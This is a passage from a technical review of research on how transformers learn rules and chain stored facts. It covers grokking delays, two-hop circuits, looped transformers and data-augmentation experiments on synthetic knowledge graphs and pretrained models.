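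Description length and weight norm measure simplicity differently. Description length counts the choices needed to specify a rule and depends on the language in which the rule is written. Weight norm depends on the sizes of the numbers with which a particular network implements the rule. A single weight of 10 adds 100 to the squared norm, while a hundred different weights near 0.1 add about 1 in total but take far longer to write down. If weights are assumed to follow a bell curve around zero, weight decay can be read as a penalty on the description length of the weights, but not on that of the grammar rules. A network that implements a short grammar therefore need not have a small weight norm. Weight decay also acts on the network at every step, whereas ordinary training does not penalize the length of its grammar. The Bayesian comparison indicates which rule an ideal learner would choose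 but does not explain a delay, as Ahuja and colleagues acknowledge.

### Data and random seeds

Qin and colleagues traced the choice of rule to the copying examples. They kept all the questions, varied the copied statements, and trained 50 networks on each mixture. The important statements were center-embedded, meaning that a clause separates the subject from its verb, as in "the dog that doesn't bark does chase the cats". In right-branching statements, the extra clause comes after the main one.

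| Copied statements | Result on the generalization set |
|---|---|
| Right-branching only | about 25 percent, as if guessing |
| 99 percent right-branching, 1 percent center-embedded | 0 percent: the linear rule |
| 99 percent center-embedded, 1 percent right-branching | markedly worse than with center-embedded statements alone |
| Center-embedded only | strong preference for the hierarchical rule |

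Copying a sentence does not show how to form its question, so these examples affect the choice of rule only indirectly. A network trained as a language model must also predict the copied statements, and nearest-word patterns predict the verb poorly when a clause separates it from its subject. Ahuja and colleagues also saw generalization on questions fall sharply when they removed the copying examples. Generalization on tense, where the training and test sentences have the same structure, hardly changed.

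The number of distinct sentence structures also mattered, even with the number of sentences held fixed. With fewer than five structures among the center-embedded copies, networks applied the hierarchical rule to familiar structures but performed at about chance on very different ones. With 5 to 20, their accuracy fluctuated during training, and with 50 or more, they reliably learned the hierarchical rule. This is the closest counterpart here to a critical dataset size, measured in distinct sentence structures rather than individual examples.

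Qin and colleagues attribute the delay to competition between the parts of the data that favor each rule, and say that a network learns one rule without delay when no part of the data favors the other. The fast learning on Ahuja and colleagues' disambiguated data is consistent with this. Competition does not explain why the linear rule comes first. The subnetwork search found it about 3,000 steps before the hierarchical rule.

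Networks trained on the same data can learn different rules depending on the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. Qin and colleagues tested their networks every 2,000 steps and found that out-of-domain accuracy often oscillated widely while in-domain accuracy stayed perfect. The runs that settled ended at either 0 or 100 percent. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 80 networks on each of several mixtures for 600,000 steps, twice as long as Murty and colleagues. When 10 percent of the rule-inducing sentences favored the hierarchical rule, the average score jumped from near 0 to 80 percent, but individual networks scored either 0 or between 80 and 100 percent. Longer training thus does not make every network that follows the linear rule switch to the hierarchical one.

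Outcomes varied more among deeper networks. When 90 percent of those sentences favored the hierarchical rule, Zhao and colleagues' three-layer networks clustered around 70 percent, while most six-layer networks reached 100 percent and some stayed at 0. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the smaller networks lack the capacity to apply either rule consistently. This split also affects how to read Murty and colleagues' curves, which average ten runs and rise gradually. An average rises gradually even if each run jumps at a different time, so the curves do not show that any single network learned the hierarchical rule gradually.

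## How transformers come to chain two stored facts

Answering "When was Barack's wife born?" from memory takes two facts: Barack's wife is Michelle, and Michelle was born in 1964. A language model can write down the first fact and then recall the second. In implicit reasoning, it must give the year without writing any intermediate steps, so it has to combine the facts while the question passes through its layers. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained transformers from scratch on invented facts and found that they can learn to do this, but only long after fitting their training data.

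The general solution here still requires the network to store individual facts in its weights, because no rule can work out whom an invented person married. In modular addition, by contrast, a network that has learned the rotation method no longer needs to store any sums.

### A graph of invented facts

Wang and colleagues generated a random knowledge graph, a set of entities connected by relations. The main version has 2,000 entities and 200 kinds of relation. Each entity has 20 relations, each leading to another random entity, which makes 40,000 atomic facts of the form (Barack, wife, Michelle). An inferred fact follows from two atomic facts that share an entity. Since (Barack, wife) leads to Michelle and (Michelle, birth year) leads to 1964, (Barack, wife, birth year) leads to 1964. Michelle, the bridge entity, does not appear in the question. Every entity and relation has its own arbitrary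 token, so a model can't use the wording to guess the answer.

They then split the atomic facts at random into 38,000 in-distribution facts and 2,000 out-of-distribution facts. The training set contained all 40,000 atomic facts, plus some of the inferred facts that chain two in-distribution facts. Each out-of-distribution fact therefore appeared in training on its own but never in a chain. The in-distribution test used new chains of in-distribution facts, and the out-of-distribution test used chains of out-of-distribution facts. A network that can chain any two facts it has learned should pass both.

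The main setting in these experiments is the ratio of inferred to atomic facts:

φ = (inferred facts in the training set) / (in-distribution atomic facts)

With φ = 7.2, the training set contains 273,600 inferred facts. The ratio cannot go much above 19, because each in-distribution fact leads to a bridge entity that has about 19 in-distribution facts of its own. A ratio of 7.2 covers 38 percent of the possible in-distribution chains, and 18 covers about 95 percent.

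### Late generalization on two tasks

The network was an eight-layer transformer with the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, trained with a weight decay of 0.1. At φ = 7.2, its training accuracy passed 99 percent at about step 14,000. Until then, its accuracy on the in-distribution test had never exceeded 9.2 percent. That accuracy approached 100 percent after about 700,000 steps, 50 times as many. Accuracy on the out-of-distribution test stayed at zero, even when Wang and colleagues continued training to two million steps.

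With batches of 512, the network had made about 23 passes over its training set when it fitted the data and about 1,100 when it generalized. This delay was long, but much shorter in passes than the one in the division run. The curve nearly meets the three conditions for grokking in the strict sense, but 9.2 percent is well above the 0.05 percent expected from guessing among 2,000 entities.

A higher ratio shortened the delay. At φ = 18, test accuracy reached 96.7 percent before training accuracy had saturated, so there was no delay. Larger networks needed fewer steps but otherwise behaved the same way. When Wang and colleagues gave each entity a two-token name, like a first name and a surname, the models still generalized every time, but they took longer when more entities shared a name.

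The second task was comparison. The graph had 1,000 entities with 20 attributes each, and every attribute took one of 20 ordered values. Given two entities and an attribute such as age, the network had to answer whether the first entity was younger than the second, older, or the same age. Each atomic fact was one entity's value for one attribute, and 10 percent of these facts never appeared in a training comparison. At φ = 7.2, the network again generalized only long after it had fitted the training data, but this time it also learned to compare entities using these out-of-distribution facts.

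This result is more impressive than the in-distribution result for composition because, judging by the size of the graph, the training comparisons covered less than one percent of the possible in-distribution pairs. The network was therefore very unlikely to have seen anything close to a given test question.

### The two-hop circuit

Wang and colleagues used two tools to find out how the networks solved these tasks. The logit lens applies a network's final output step to the list of numbers at an intermediate layer, to see which token that list would produce. Causal tracing tests whether a particular list affects the answer. The experimenter runs the network on a question such as (Barack, wife, birth year), then on a version with one token changed, for example "mother" in place of "wife", so that the answer is different. The experimenter then repeats the original run but replaces one list,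 such as the one at the position of "wife" after layer 5, with the matching list from the changed run. If the answer changes, the network was using that list. Wang and colleagues did this for 300 training questions on networks saved at different stages of training.

Once the networks had generalized, the important steps were these:

| Layers | Composition: Barack, wife, birth year | Comparison: age, Ann, Ben |
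|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | retrieve "Michelle" at the position of "wife", and carry "birth year" forward at its own position | retrieve Ann's age at the position of "Ann" and Ben's age at the position of "Ben" |
| 5 to 8 | combine "Michelle" with "birth year" and retrieve 1964 | compare the two ages and choose among "younger", "older" and "the same age", which the network has prepared at the position of "age" |
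| Where the network needs its facts | lower layers for the first hop, upper layers for the second | lower layers only |

During the delay on the composition task, the answer went from hardly depending on the list that holds "Michelle" to depending on it strongly. The second relation also became easier to read at its own position after layer 5. Wang and colleagues conclude that the network first mapped the three input tokens directly to a stored answer and then gradually built the second hop in its upper layers.

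The logit lens could find the bridge entity at the position of the first relation throughout the delay, but finding it there is poor evidence that a network uses it to chain facts. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, give a simpler explanation. Each position in these transformers receives information only from earlier positions, so the logit lens gives the same list at "wife" whether or not another relation follows. The atomic fact (Barack, wife, Michelle) trains the network to produce "Michelle" there. In their own experiment, the logit lens found the right bridge entity for 92 percent of in-distribution cases while the network was still memorizing.

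In a more demanding test, Ye and colleagues took the list that should hold the bridge entity in one question and inserted it at the same place in a different question. If the list represents Michelle, inserting it into a question about the employer of Ann's brother should produce Michelle's employer. They counted a trial as a success only if the network gave exactly that answer. The insertion worked mainly in the middle layers at the position of the first relation, and hardly ever before the network had generalized. This is better evidence for a two-hop circuit than a change of answer alone, because the two-hop explanation predicts the specific new answer.

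The division of layers may be less clear in other models. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (Lin, Chen and Xu, 2025) cites a finding that the answer can become readable at an earlier layer than the bridge entity, the reverse of the order in this circuit.

### Which hop fails

The circuit explains why the two tasks differ. In the composition task, the second hop happens in the upper layers, so the network needs a copy of the fact (Michelle, birth year, 1964) there. Training pushes the network to store that copy only if the fact appears as the second hop of some training question. An out-of-distribution fact never does, so the network stores it only in the lower layers, where it can be used to answer the atomic question. In the comparison task, the network retrieves both facts in the lower layers, so one copy of each is enough. Wang and colleagues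 checked that the first half of the composition circuit still worked on out-of-distribution questions, with the right bridge entity and the second relation in their usual places after layer 5.

If this explanation is right, an out-of-distribution fact should cause trouble only as the second hop. Wang and colleagues tested only questions in which both facts were out-of-distribution, but Ye and colleagues separated the four combinations. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, repeated the experiment at φ = 7.2. They also tested a looped transformer, which passes its input through the same four layers twice:

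| First fact | Second fact | Standard transformer | Looped transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| in-distribution | in-distribution | perfect, after a delay | 100 percent |
| out-of-distribution | in-distribution | improves later still | 97 percent |
| in-distribution | out-of-distribution | fails | 97 percent |
| out-of-distribution | out-of-distribution | fails | 84 percent |

Ye and colleagues describe three stages of learning in the standard transformer. The network memorizes its training set, then generalizes to new chains of in-distribution facts, and finally learns to use an out-of-distribution fact as the first hop. The last stage was so slow that they allowed up to three weeks of training. They also trained a much larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the stages came in the same order, although accuracy in the last stage fluctuated widely. In chains of three facts, an out-of-distribution fact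 worked only as the first hop.

The second hop needs specific training. Ye and colleagues removed some atomic facts from the second position of every training chain but kept them everywhere else, including the first position. The network failed on test questions that needed these facts as a second hop, while its accuracy on other questions did not change. It also learned to use facts as second hops earlier when they appeared more often in that position. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar limit for invented people described in ordinary English.

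Ye and colleagues attribute the delay in the first hop to how the network represents a bridge entity. "Barack's wife" and "Malia's mother" both lead to Michelle, but early in training the two phrases produce quite different lists of numbers, so the upper layers can learn what follows from one list without learning what follows from the other. As training continued, the lists for the same entity became similar, and accuracy on new in-distribution chains rose at the same time. Lists from out-of-distribution facts became similar to the others later, when the network began to use those facts as first hops.

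This last step happened when 80 percent of the atomic facts were in-distribution, but not when 50 or 30 percent were. It also failed when Ye and colleagues removed the in-distribution atomic facts from training. They call the network's success with out-of-distribution first hops illusory because it depends on this alignment of representations. That seems too harsh, since the network does retrieve the right bridge entity and then the right second fact.

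However, a network trained only on chained questions, without the in-distribution atomic facts, still learned to answer new in-distribution questions, but much later. Ye and colleagues suggest that the atomic facts speed up learning by limiting the forms that the list at the first relation can take, since the network must be able to produce the bridge entity from it.

Zhang and colleagues found that when a model recalls a single fact, the lower layers retrieve the answer and the upper layers only pass it on. At the relation in (Michelle, birth year), the lower layers have retrieved 1964 by layer 5, and an almost linear operation turns the result into the final output. Training on single facts therefore doesn't teach the upper layers to retrieve an answer from a bridge entity and a relation. To test this, they continued training only the upper layers on the out-of-distribution atomic facts,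 presenting each fact as a pair of internal lists in the form that the second hop uses. They added no chained questions, yet accuracy on questions with an out-of-distribution second hop improved substantially. This is good evidence for the storage explanation, because the extra training supplied little more than the missing copy of the facts.

### Counting what each solution must store

Wang and colleagues explain the delay on in-distribution questions by circuit efficiency, as Varma and colleagues did for arithmetic. They compare how many facts each type of circuit must store. A memorizing circuit stores every atomic fact and every inferred fact in the training set. A circuit that chains facts stores every atomic fact in the lower layers and a second copy, in the upper layers, of each fact that appears as a second hop, so it never stores more than twice the number of atomic facts.

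Let N be the number of atomic facts, of which 95 percent are in-distribution. The counts are then

memorizing: N + 0.95φN

chaining: at most N + 0.95N

The first count grows with φ, but the limit on the second does not. The sizes that follow from these formulas are:

| Entities | φ | Entries for memorizing | Entries for chaining, at most | Memorizing ÷ chaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 3.6 | 176,800 | 78,000 | 2.3 |
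| 2,000 | 7.2 | 313,600 | 78,000 | 4.0 |
| 2,000 | 18 | 724,000 | 78,000 | 9.3 |
| 4,000 | 7.2 | 627,200 | 156,000 | 4.0 |

Doubling the number of entities doubles both counts, so N cancels and the last column depends only on φ. If the advantage of chaining determines how fast the model generalizes, more chains per fact should shorten the delay, but a larger graph with the same ratio should not. Wang and colleagues observed both. When they changed the number of entities and kept φ at 9, the gap between the training and test curves stayed about the same. However, they plotted these curves against epochs, and an epoch has more steps for a larger graph, so the larger graph still took more steps to generalize.

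They present this as a correction to explanations based on a critical dataset size, and propose that the distribution of the data matters instead. The correction is more about how to measure the data than about the theory. Varma and colleagues' argument assumes that the general circuit needs the same parameter norm however large the training set is, which is true of addition. In the knowledge graph, adding entities also adds facts that every solution has to store. If the graph stays the same, raising φ only adds training examples, which favors the general circuit, as the original argument predicts.

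The count explains why a higher ratio speeds up generalization, but unlike the critical dataset size, it doesn't produce a threshold, which here would be a ratio below which a network should keep its memorized answers permanently. Each inferred fact has exactly one second hop, so the facts that need a second copy can never outnumber the inferred facts. By this measure, chaining never takes more storage than memorizing, even at a very low ratio. A threshold would have to come from something the count leaves out, such as the weights that combine the facts.

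It is also only a proxy for the weight norm that each circuit needs. An entry for an inferred fact depends on three tokens and an entry for an atomic fact on two, so they may not need equally large weights. The tests on modular addition are stronger evidence for circuit efficiency than this argument, because Varma and colleagues measured norms directly.

At φ = 9, Wang and colleagues found that stronger weight decay made generalization happen earlier and weaker decay delayed it, as the efficiency account predicts. They attribute the change of circuit partly to weight decay and partly to the training process's own tendency toward efficient solutions.

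However, the delay is too long to fit the waiting-time formula of Liu and colleagues. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a weight decay of 0.1, decay alone would shrink the weights by a factor of 2.7 every 100,000 steps. For the formula to give a delay of nearly 700,000 steps, the weights would have to start about a thousand times too large. In the cases given earlier, the weights of the networks that Truong and colleagues trained on arithmetic shrank by a factor of about five at most. More likely, the slow part is building a second store of facts in the upper layers, and weight decay affects how strongly training favors it.

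### Sharing layers or changing the data

If the problem is that the upper layers cannot use facts from the lower ones, sharing weights between the two halves of the network should help. Wang and colleagues did this at φ = 12.6, giving the last four layers the same weights as the first four. The network then learned to answer out-of-distribution questions, though much later than in-distribution ones. With shared weights, one copy of each fact can serve both hops, so the second copy in the storage count is unnecessary.

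Shared weights are not enough on their own, which may be why the improvement takes so long. The layers receive Michelle as an input token on the first pass and as the result of an earlier computation on the second. The same weights can look up her birth year in both cases only if the two forms are similar. Zhang and colleagues measured this similarity by comparing the list for the bridge entity at layer 5 with the list that the same entity has at layer 1 when it is an input token. The cosine similarity was 0.81 in their looped transformer and about zero in the standard one. Looping worked less well with a more modern design based on Llama, Meta's family of language models, where accuracy was 54 percent when both facts were out-of-distribution.

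Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, varied the number of passes through a block of four shared layers on the same kind of graph. With one pass, which makes an ordinary four-layer transformer, the network never generalized to chains of out-of-distribution facts. With two passes it generalized after about 7,000 epochs, and with four passes after about 2,000. An ordinary eight-layer transformer, which does as much computation as two passes, stayed at zero accuracy on these chains. In the shared-weight networks, out-of-distribution accuracy rose only after in-distribution accuracy was nearly perfect, so there were two successive delays.

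Wang and colleagues conclude that the failure comes from the transformer's design, which does not let layers share what they store. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, show that changing the data can also solve the problem, at least on a small graph. They kept the standard eight-layer transformer and added a second version of each atomic fact to the training set, with a placeholder token in front. In (placeholder, Michelle, birth year), for example, "Michelle" is in the position that "wife" has in a chained question. They added no chained questions that used out-of-distribution facts.

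With this change, the network learned to answer out-of-distribution questions perfectly after a delay, on a graph of 200 entities and 20 relations with φ = 12.6. Without it, accuracy stayed near zero. Three further experiments show what the change depends on:

- When only the out-of-distribution facts appeared in the new format, the network did not generalize to them. The in-distribution facts had to appear in the same format, probably because they link it to the chained questions.
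- When only some of the out-of-distribution facts appeared in the new format, the network generalized partially.
- When Venuto and Venuto removed all the chained questions, the network failed on both tests.

On the original graph of 2,000 entities, however, out-of-distribution accuracy did not reach 100 percent within the same number of steps. Venuto and Venuto expect more training would close the gap, but they lacked the computing power to test this. When only some of the out-of-distribution facts appeared in the new format, the network on the larger graph did not generalize to them at all. So a standard transformer can chain facts it has only seen alone, but it seems to need every fact in a form that matches the second hop.

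Lin, Chen and Xu tried a different change to the data, the identity bridge, which trains the network to map each bridge entity to itself. Their networks answered two-hop questions without training on any, but only on simple datasets, and accuracy fell as the task became more complex. When Venuto and Venuto adapted the method to their graph, accuracy on both tests stayed at zero.

### Whether the wait is worthwhile

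The strongest argument for training a network until it groks comes from a harder version of the comparison task. Wang and colleagues left the out-of-distribution entities' values out of the training set and added some comparisons between out-of-distribution and in-distribution entities. To compare two out-of-distribution entities, Ann and Ben, the network had to find two in-distribution entities that connected them, among a very large number of facts. Suppose the training set shows that Ann is older than Carl and that Dora is older than Ben. If the network's stored ages show that Carl is older than Dora, then Ann must be older than Ben. The grokked transformer was right 99.3 percent of the time. GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two leading language models of the time, received the facts as text instead and scored between 11 and 37 percent, where guessing would give 33. The result shows that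 a network can work out facts it never saw and store them in its weights, but it is a poor guide to how current language models would do on the same text.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, doubt that the long training is worthwhile. They trained a parameter-sharing transformer on the graph of 2,000 entities with φ = 18, and used the logit lens to check whether it found the right bridge entity in its intermediate layers. The network fitted its training data by about step 100,000. Over the next 200,000 steps, it began to find the right bridge entity consistently on out-of-distribution questions, but its final answers to them became reliable only after about a million steps.

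He and colleagues then added chained questions in which each out-of-distribution fact appeared once as a first hop and once as a second hop, always paired with an in-distribution fact. The network never trained on the test questions, which chain two out-of-distribution facts. Within 300,000 steps, whenever it answered a test question correctly, it had also found the right bridge entity, as did the network trained for a million steps. He and colleagues conclude that the two networks reason the same way, and that long training only fits the remaining facts into a path that already exists for the in-distribution ones.

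This shows that better data can replace most of the prolonged training, but it is weaker evidence that the grokked and non-grokked networks have the same circuit. The comparison relies on reading the bridge entity with the logit lens, and Ye and colleagues found that a network can hold a readable bridge entity without using it. The high ratio also matters because, at φ = 18, Wang and colleagues' standard transformer answered nearly all in-distribution questions before its training accuracy saturated. If the same is true of the parameter-sharing network, it had little left to grok on those questions, and we would expect early and late versions of it to handle them in the same way.

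He and colleagues also produced a case of what they call fake grokking. When they added chained questions that used the out-of-distribution facts only as second hops, out-of-distribution accuracy rose late, with a curve like that of ordinary grokking. But the logit lens did not show the correct bridge entity in the intermediate layers when the network answered correctly. The network may have found another way to reach the answer, or it may have represented the bridge entity in a form the logit lens cannot read, as Ye and colleagues observed in one experiment. These possibilities can't be distinguished from the accuracy curve alone, so late generalization does not prove that a network has formed the expected circuit.

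The networks also differed in how well they used new facts. He and colleagues continued training each network on 2,000 new atomic facts, together with 8,000 of the old ones and the chained questions that follow from the old ones. They did not include any chained questions that used the new facts. The results were:

- **New fact as the first hop.** A network with the two-hop circuit could often find the new bridge entity and complete the question immediately.
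- **New fact as the second hop.** The same network found the right bridge entity but failed to answer. It needed either another long period of training or many more examples that used the new facts in chains.
- **Fake grokking.** The network memorized the new facts but could not combine them with old ones.

The failure of the fake-grokked network supports He and colleagues' view that it had learned something different from chaining. The failure on second hops is more surprising, because these networks share weights between layers, so any fact the first pass can retrieve should in principle be available to the second. Perhaps the network has to learn, for each new fact, how to retrieve it from an internal representation of the entity. It learned this for the original facts during a million steps of training, and brief further training on single facts does not seem to teach it this for the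 new ones.

All of this evidence comes from parameter-sharing transformers, as He and colleagues acknowledge. They tried only a few ways of adding data because each run took a long time, and they could not establish which mixtures lead to fake grokking and which lead to the two-hop circuit.

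## Chaining facts in natural text and in pretrained models

The transformers that learned to chain facts were trained on arbitrary tokens, with several chained questions for every atomic fact. Chained facts are probably rarer in ordinary text. A page that gives Michelle's birth year, for example, seldom also gives it as the birth year of Barack's wife. Larger models trained on text may therefore never encounter the conditions that produced the two-hop circuit.

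### Adding chained questions to a real dataset

Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025), in *Grokking in the Wild*, tried to produce grokking with facts from 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of questions that each take more than one fact from Wikipedia to answer. They reported that its ratio of inferred to atomic facts was about 0.5, compared with 7.2 in the main runs of Wang and colleagues. To raise the ratio, they used OpenAI's language models GPT-4o and o1-mini to write more facts and questions.

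| | Comparison | Composition |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Are these two places in the same country? | What nationality is this duke's mother? |
| Atomic and inferred facts at the start | 120 and 60 | 200 and 100 |
| Atomic and inferred facts after the additions | 1,000 and 8,000 | 800 and 5,000 |
| Ratio after the additions | 8 | 6.25 |
| In-distribution accuracy with the additions | 100 percent | 93 percent |
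| Out-of-distribution accuracy without the additions | 59 percent | 3 percent |
| Out-of-distribution accuracy with the additions | 96 percent | 7 percent |

The model was an eight-layer transformer, trained from scratch with a weight decay of 1 for up to 300,000 steps. With batches of 512, that is up to about 17,000 passes through the 9,000 comparison examples.

The comparison questions have yes-or-no answers, and Abramov and colleagues say they balanced the classes, so guessing would give about 50 percent. Without the additions, the network did barely better. With them, its out-of-distribution accuracy kept rising after training accuracy had reached 100 percent. This is close to grokking in the strict sense, although the paper reports only the best of three runs.

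Accuracy on out-of-distribution composition questions did not rise late in training. The same split appeared on the synthetic graph, even at a high ratio. The 95 to 100 percent accuracy on the dataset claimed in the paper's abstract is for comparison, not out-of-distribution composition.

The experimenters also supplied most of the structure. Language models wrote more than 99 percent of the final comparison questions and 88 percent of the atomic facts behind them. All of those facts linked a place to its country, and the original facts covered only five countries. For composition, a language model turned the text into a graph, the pipeline added links and sampled paths through it, and a language model rewrote the paths as questions in the dataset's style. When the facts appeared in full paragraphs instead of short triples, the network learned more slowly and improved only modestly on out-of-distribution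 questions. The main result is therefore closer to learning the synthetic graph with real place names than to learning from natural text.

Abramov and colleagues also claim that even false additions can help, but their curves compare data with and without additions, so they cannot isolate the effect of the false ones.

### The cost of longer chains

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, asked what happens when a question needs three or four facts. They invented 500 people and gave each one 20 relations, such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert". A two-hop question asks for the teacher of Jennifer's instructor. They arranged the people in five layers of 100, with every relation leading to the next layer, and asked only about people in the bottom layer. The network was a 12-layer GPT-2 with 124 million weights, and it trained from scratch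 on all the individual facts plus a sample of the questions. They counted a score above 80 percent on unseen questions as success:

| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions needed | Share of possible questions | Needed with a curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 (the smallest number tried) | 50 percent | not applicable |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25 percent | 40,000 |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 12.5 percent | 100,000 |

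In every row, the network had to store the same 10,000 individual facts, so the ratio of questions to facts that it needed rose from 2 to 20 to 200. The ratio needed for two hops is therefore a poor predictor of the ratio needed for four. But the required share of the possible questions fell, so the network was not simply memorizing most of them.

Yao and colleagues attribute the growth to the number of possible relation sequences. When they allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions of a four-hop question, 20,000 questions were enough again. But fixing both relations also lets a network replace two lookups with a single stored link from each person to the person two layers up, so the test does not fully separate the possible causes.

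Longer chains also needed deeper networks. On a smaller dataset of 250 people and 10 relations, accuracy in percent was:

| Layers | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31 | 13 | 25 |
| 3 | 96 | 55 | 38 |
| 4 | 97 | 100 | 83 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 95 |

Yao and colleagues support this with a theorem. For k hops, and for some sets of relations, the number of layers L must satisfy

L ≥ k / (8pdH)

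Here p is the number of bits per number, d is the network's width and H is the number of attention heads per layer. The proof assumes that attention does not depend on which person the question names. It treats the network as a channel that must carry a description of the whole chain of relations to the end of the question, and counts how many bits the attention heads can carry. For the paper's own network with 32-bit numbers, 8pdH is about 2.4 million, so the theorem would allow one layer to handle any realistic chain. The theorem shows how depth must grow in the worst case, but it does not explain why four hops took four or five layers. Interventions on the network's internal activations explain this better, because they showed that the network looked up one bridge entity after another in successively higher layers.

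The curriculum in the last column of the data requirements table started with two-hop questions and added longer ones in stages. For four hops, it also used 32,000 two-hop and 100,000 three-hop questions, for a total of 232,000, about a ninth of the original two million. Mixing the same questions together from the start helped only a little. Training in stages probably worked better because the later stages could build on lookups that the network had already learned. Without a curriculum, the lookups for the first three hops appeared together, around step 17,000.

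Using larger or pretrained models did not remove the need for extra data. A pretrained GPT-2 needed the same multiples of data on the larger dataset, and networks of up to about 770 million weights showed the same growth in the data required on the smaller one.

These figures measure how much data the network needed to learn within a fixed number of steps, so they may overstate the minimum. With 20,000 three-hop questions, the network made at least 500 passes over its data and scored 2.5 percent, compared with 1 percent for guessing. Wang and colleagues' network needed about 1,100 passes to generalize on two hops, so a longer run might have succeeded with less data. Yao and colleagues do not report when training accuracy saturated, so it is unclear whether their late rises are grokking.

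### Facts that never appear in combination

Karmim and colleagues tested the role of combined facts in ordinary English. They invented 100,000 people with attributes such as a birthplace and an employer, and gave each person one friend and one enemy. They divided the people into two halves, with each person's friend and enemy in the same half as that person. The training text included short biographies of everyone, but only one half, the exposed people, also appeared in sentences that combined two facts. No unexposed person was the start, the bridge or the end of a chain in those sentences.

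The main networks had 124 million weights and trained from scratch. Karmim and colleagues then fine-tuned them, meaning that they trained them further on a narrower task, using questions about three quarters of the exposed people. They tested two-hop questions on the remaining exposed people and on the unexposed half:

| Combined text during pretraining | Exposed people | Unexposed people |
|---|---|---|
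| None | 1 percent | 1 percent |
| "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford" | 54 percent | 1 percent |
| "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford" | 2 percent | 2 percent |
| Both forms, as sentences and as structured triples | 76 percent | 1 percent |

Missing knowledge does not explain the scores in the last column. The network in the first row answered 97 percent of single-fact questions about unexposed people correctly. Networks got none of the two-hop questions about these people right, even when they answered both component questions correctly. A Llama-style network of the same size showed the same pattern, and GPT-2 networks with 354 and 774 million weights, trained without combined text, also scored about 1 percent.

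The scores for exposed people are weaker evidence of chaining than they look. The sentence in the second row already states the answer to a test question. Karmim and colleagues held the test questions out of fine-tuning, but the pretraining text covered the same people. That text added about 70 million tokens, or some 87 for each of the 800,000 two-hop facts about the exposed half, enough to state each one several times. The network may have recalled stated answers. Recall would also explain the failure in the third row, where the sentence names Delia Crane, so the network can predict her birthplace without using Marcus. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the networks learned associations specific to particular people rather than a reusable way of combining facts.

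### Teaching new facts to pretrained models

A model pretrained on much of the internet may already have learned to chain facts. To test this, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on facts about invented couples and birthplaces, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They used invented facts because a model can answer a real question, such as who married the performer of "Imagine", without using the bridge entity if its training data included a page that mentions both the song and the spouse.

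There were 693 such pairs of facts, with 30 paraphrases of each training question and answer. For 450 pairs, the training data included the two-hop question. For the other 243, it included only the separate facts, and Balesni and colleagues tested the models on the two-hop questions for those 243. All four models did well when they could write out the intermediate step but were at chance when they had to answer immediately. Throughout training, Llama and Qwen gave the right answers no more probability than randomly shuffled ones.

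Two attempts to help Llama failed:

- They taught the first facts using only the lower layers and the second facts using only layers 12 to 24, so that the lookups could happen in the right order.
- They added a term to the loss that rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity in its tenth layer. The model learned this for the training questions, but not for new ones.

The first failure is evidence against the idea that storing facts in the right layers is enough. Zhang and colleagues' repair of the upper layers worked in a small transformer, but they used facts in the second hop's internal form, whereas Balesni and colleagues taught facts as ordinary questions.

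Llama did much better when one of the facts was real. For example, Balesni and colleagues taught it that an invented person's favorite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that person's favorite language. Across 17 datasets of this kind, it immediately gave the correct answer to about 20 percent of the two-hop questions. It knew the new facts almost perfectly and about 65 percent of the real ones, so it combined facts in slightly under a third of the cases where it probably knew both. Since no text could link the invented person to Scala's creator, this is good evidence of implicit reasoning, which Balesni and colleagues call latent two-hop reasoning.

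Balesni and colleagues were surprised by the difference and left it unexplained. Ye and colleagues' experiments with small transformers suggest an answer. Those models could use a fact never seen in a chain as the first hop but not as the second. In the Scala experiment, the invented fact was always the first hop, and the model had learned the second from pretraining text, where people probably mention Scala's creator in many indirect ways. When both facts were invented, the second hop was new as well. If this explanation is right, models should fail to combine a real first fact with an invented second one. Balesni and colleagues conclude that models can combine two facts as long as one is natural, which is broader than the case they tested.

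Their training data also had only one two-hop question for every two atomic facts among the 450 complete chains, the same 0.5 ratio as the unaugmented 2WikiMultiHopQA data. They acknowledge that this may have put too little pressure on the models to learn chaining. They also found that putting two invented facts in the same training document, or in the prompt, raised the accuracy of immediate answers above zero. A model could learn a direct link from Russ to Showing when the facts share a document, so the shared-document result is weaker evidence of chaining than the Scala result.

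### The identity bridge

Balesni and colleagues suspect that a model represents an entity differently when it produces the name and when it reads it. Lin, Chen and Xu tested this in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*. They took the internal representation that a GPT-2 network computed for a pair such as (Barack, wife) and inserted it in place of "Michelle" in (Michelle, birth year). For out-of-distribution facts, the network never gave the right year. Its training had not required it to represent Michelle similarly when producing and reading the name.

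The identity bridge meets this requirement by training the network to answer "Michelle" when given "Michelle". When Lin, Chen and Xu included only some of these identity examples, accuracy was close to the fraction they included.

Their theory uses a one-layer model with a table W. Each input token has a row in W that gives a score to every possible answer, and the model adds the rows of the tokens in the question. They show that training tends towards the solution of

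minimize ½ ‖W‖*², with the right answer at least 1 ahead of every wrong one

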